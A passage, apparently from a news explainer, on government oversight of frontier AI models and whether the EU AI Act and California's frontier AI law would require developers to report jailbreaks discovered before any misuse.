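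The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies which don't follow this path now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers might therefore treat the framework as compulsory in practice. Sobhan reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

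Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. These are one company's commitments, but breaking them could bring back the export controls.

Two laws require developers to report incidents, but both duties depend mainly on harm. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious property damage or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent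 risk of death or serious injury. Its list of critical safety incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but not the discovery of a jailbreak.

A bypass that researchers find before anyone misuses it, like Amazon's, would probably trigger neither duty. The EU law also requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that knowingly left a dangerous jailbreak open could still be violating it.

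These duties fall on developers. A deployer may still have to report a data breach under privacy law if its jailbroken assistant reveals customers' records, just as it would if a thief had used a stolen password. If the jailbreak only produces forbidden text, the deployer's clearest obligations are probably in its contract with the developer or reseller.
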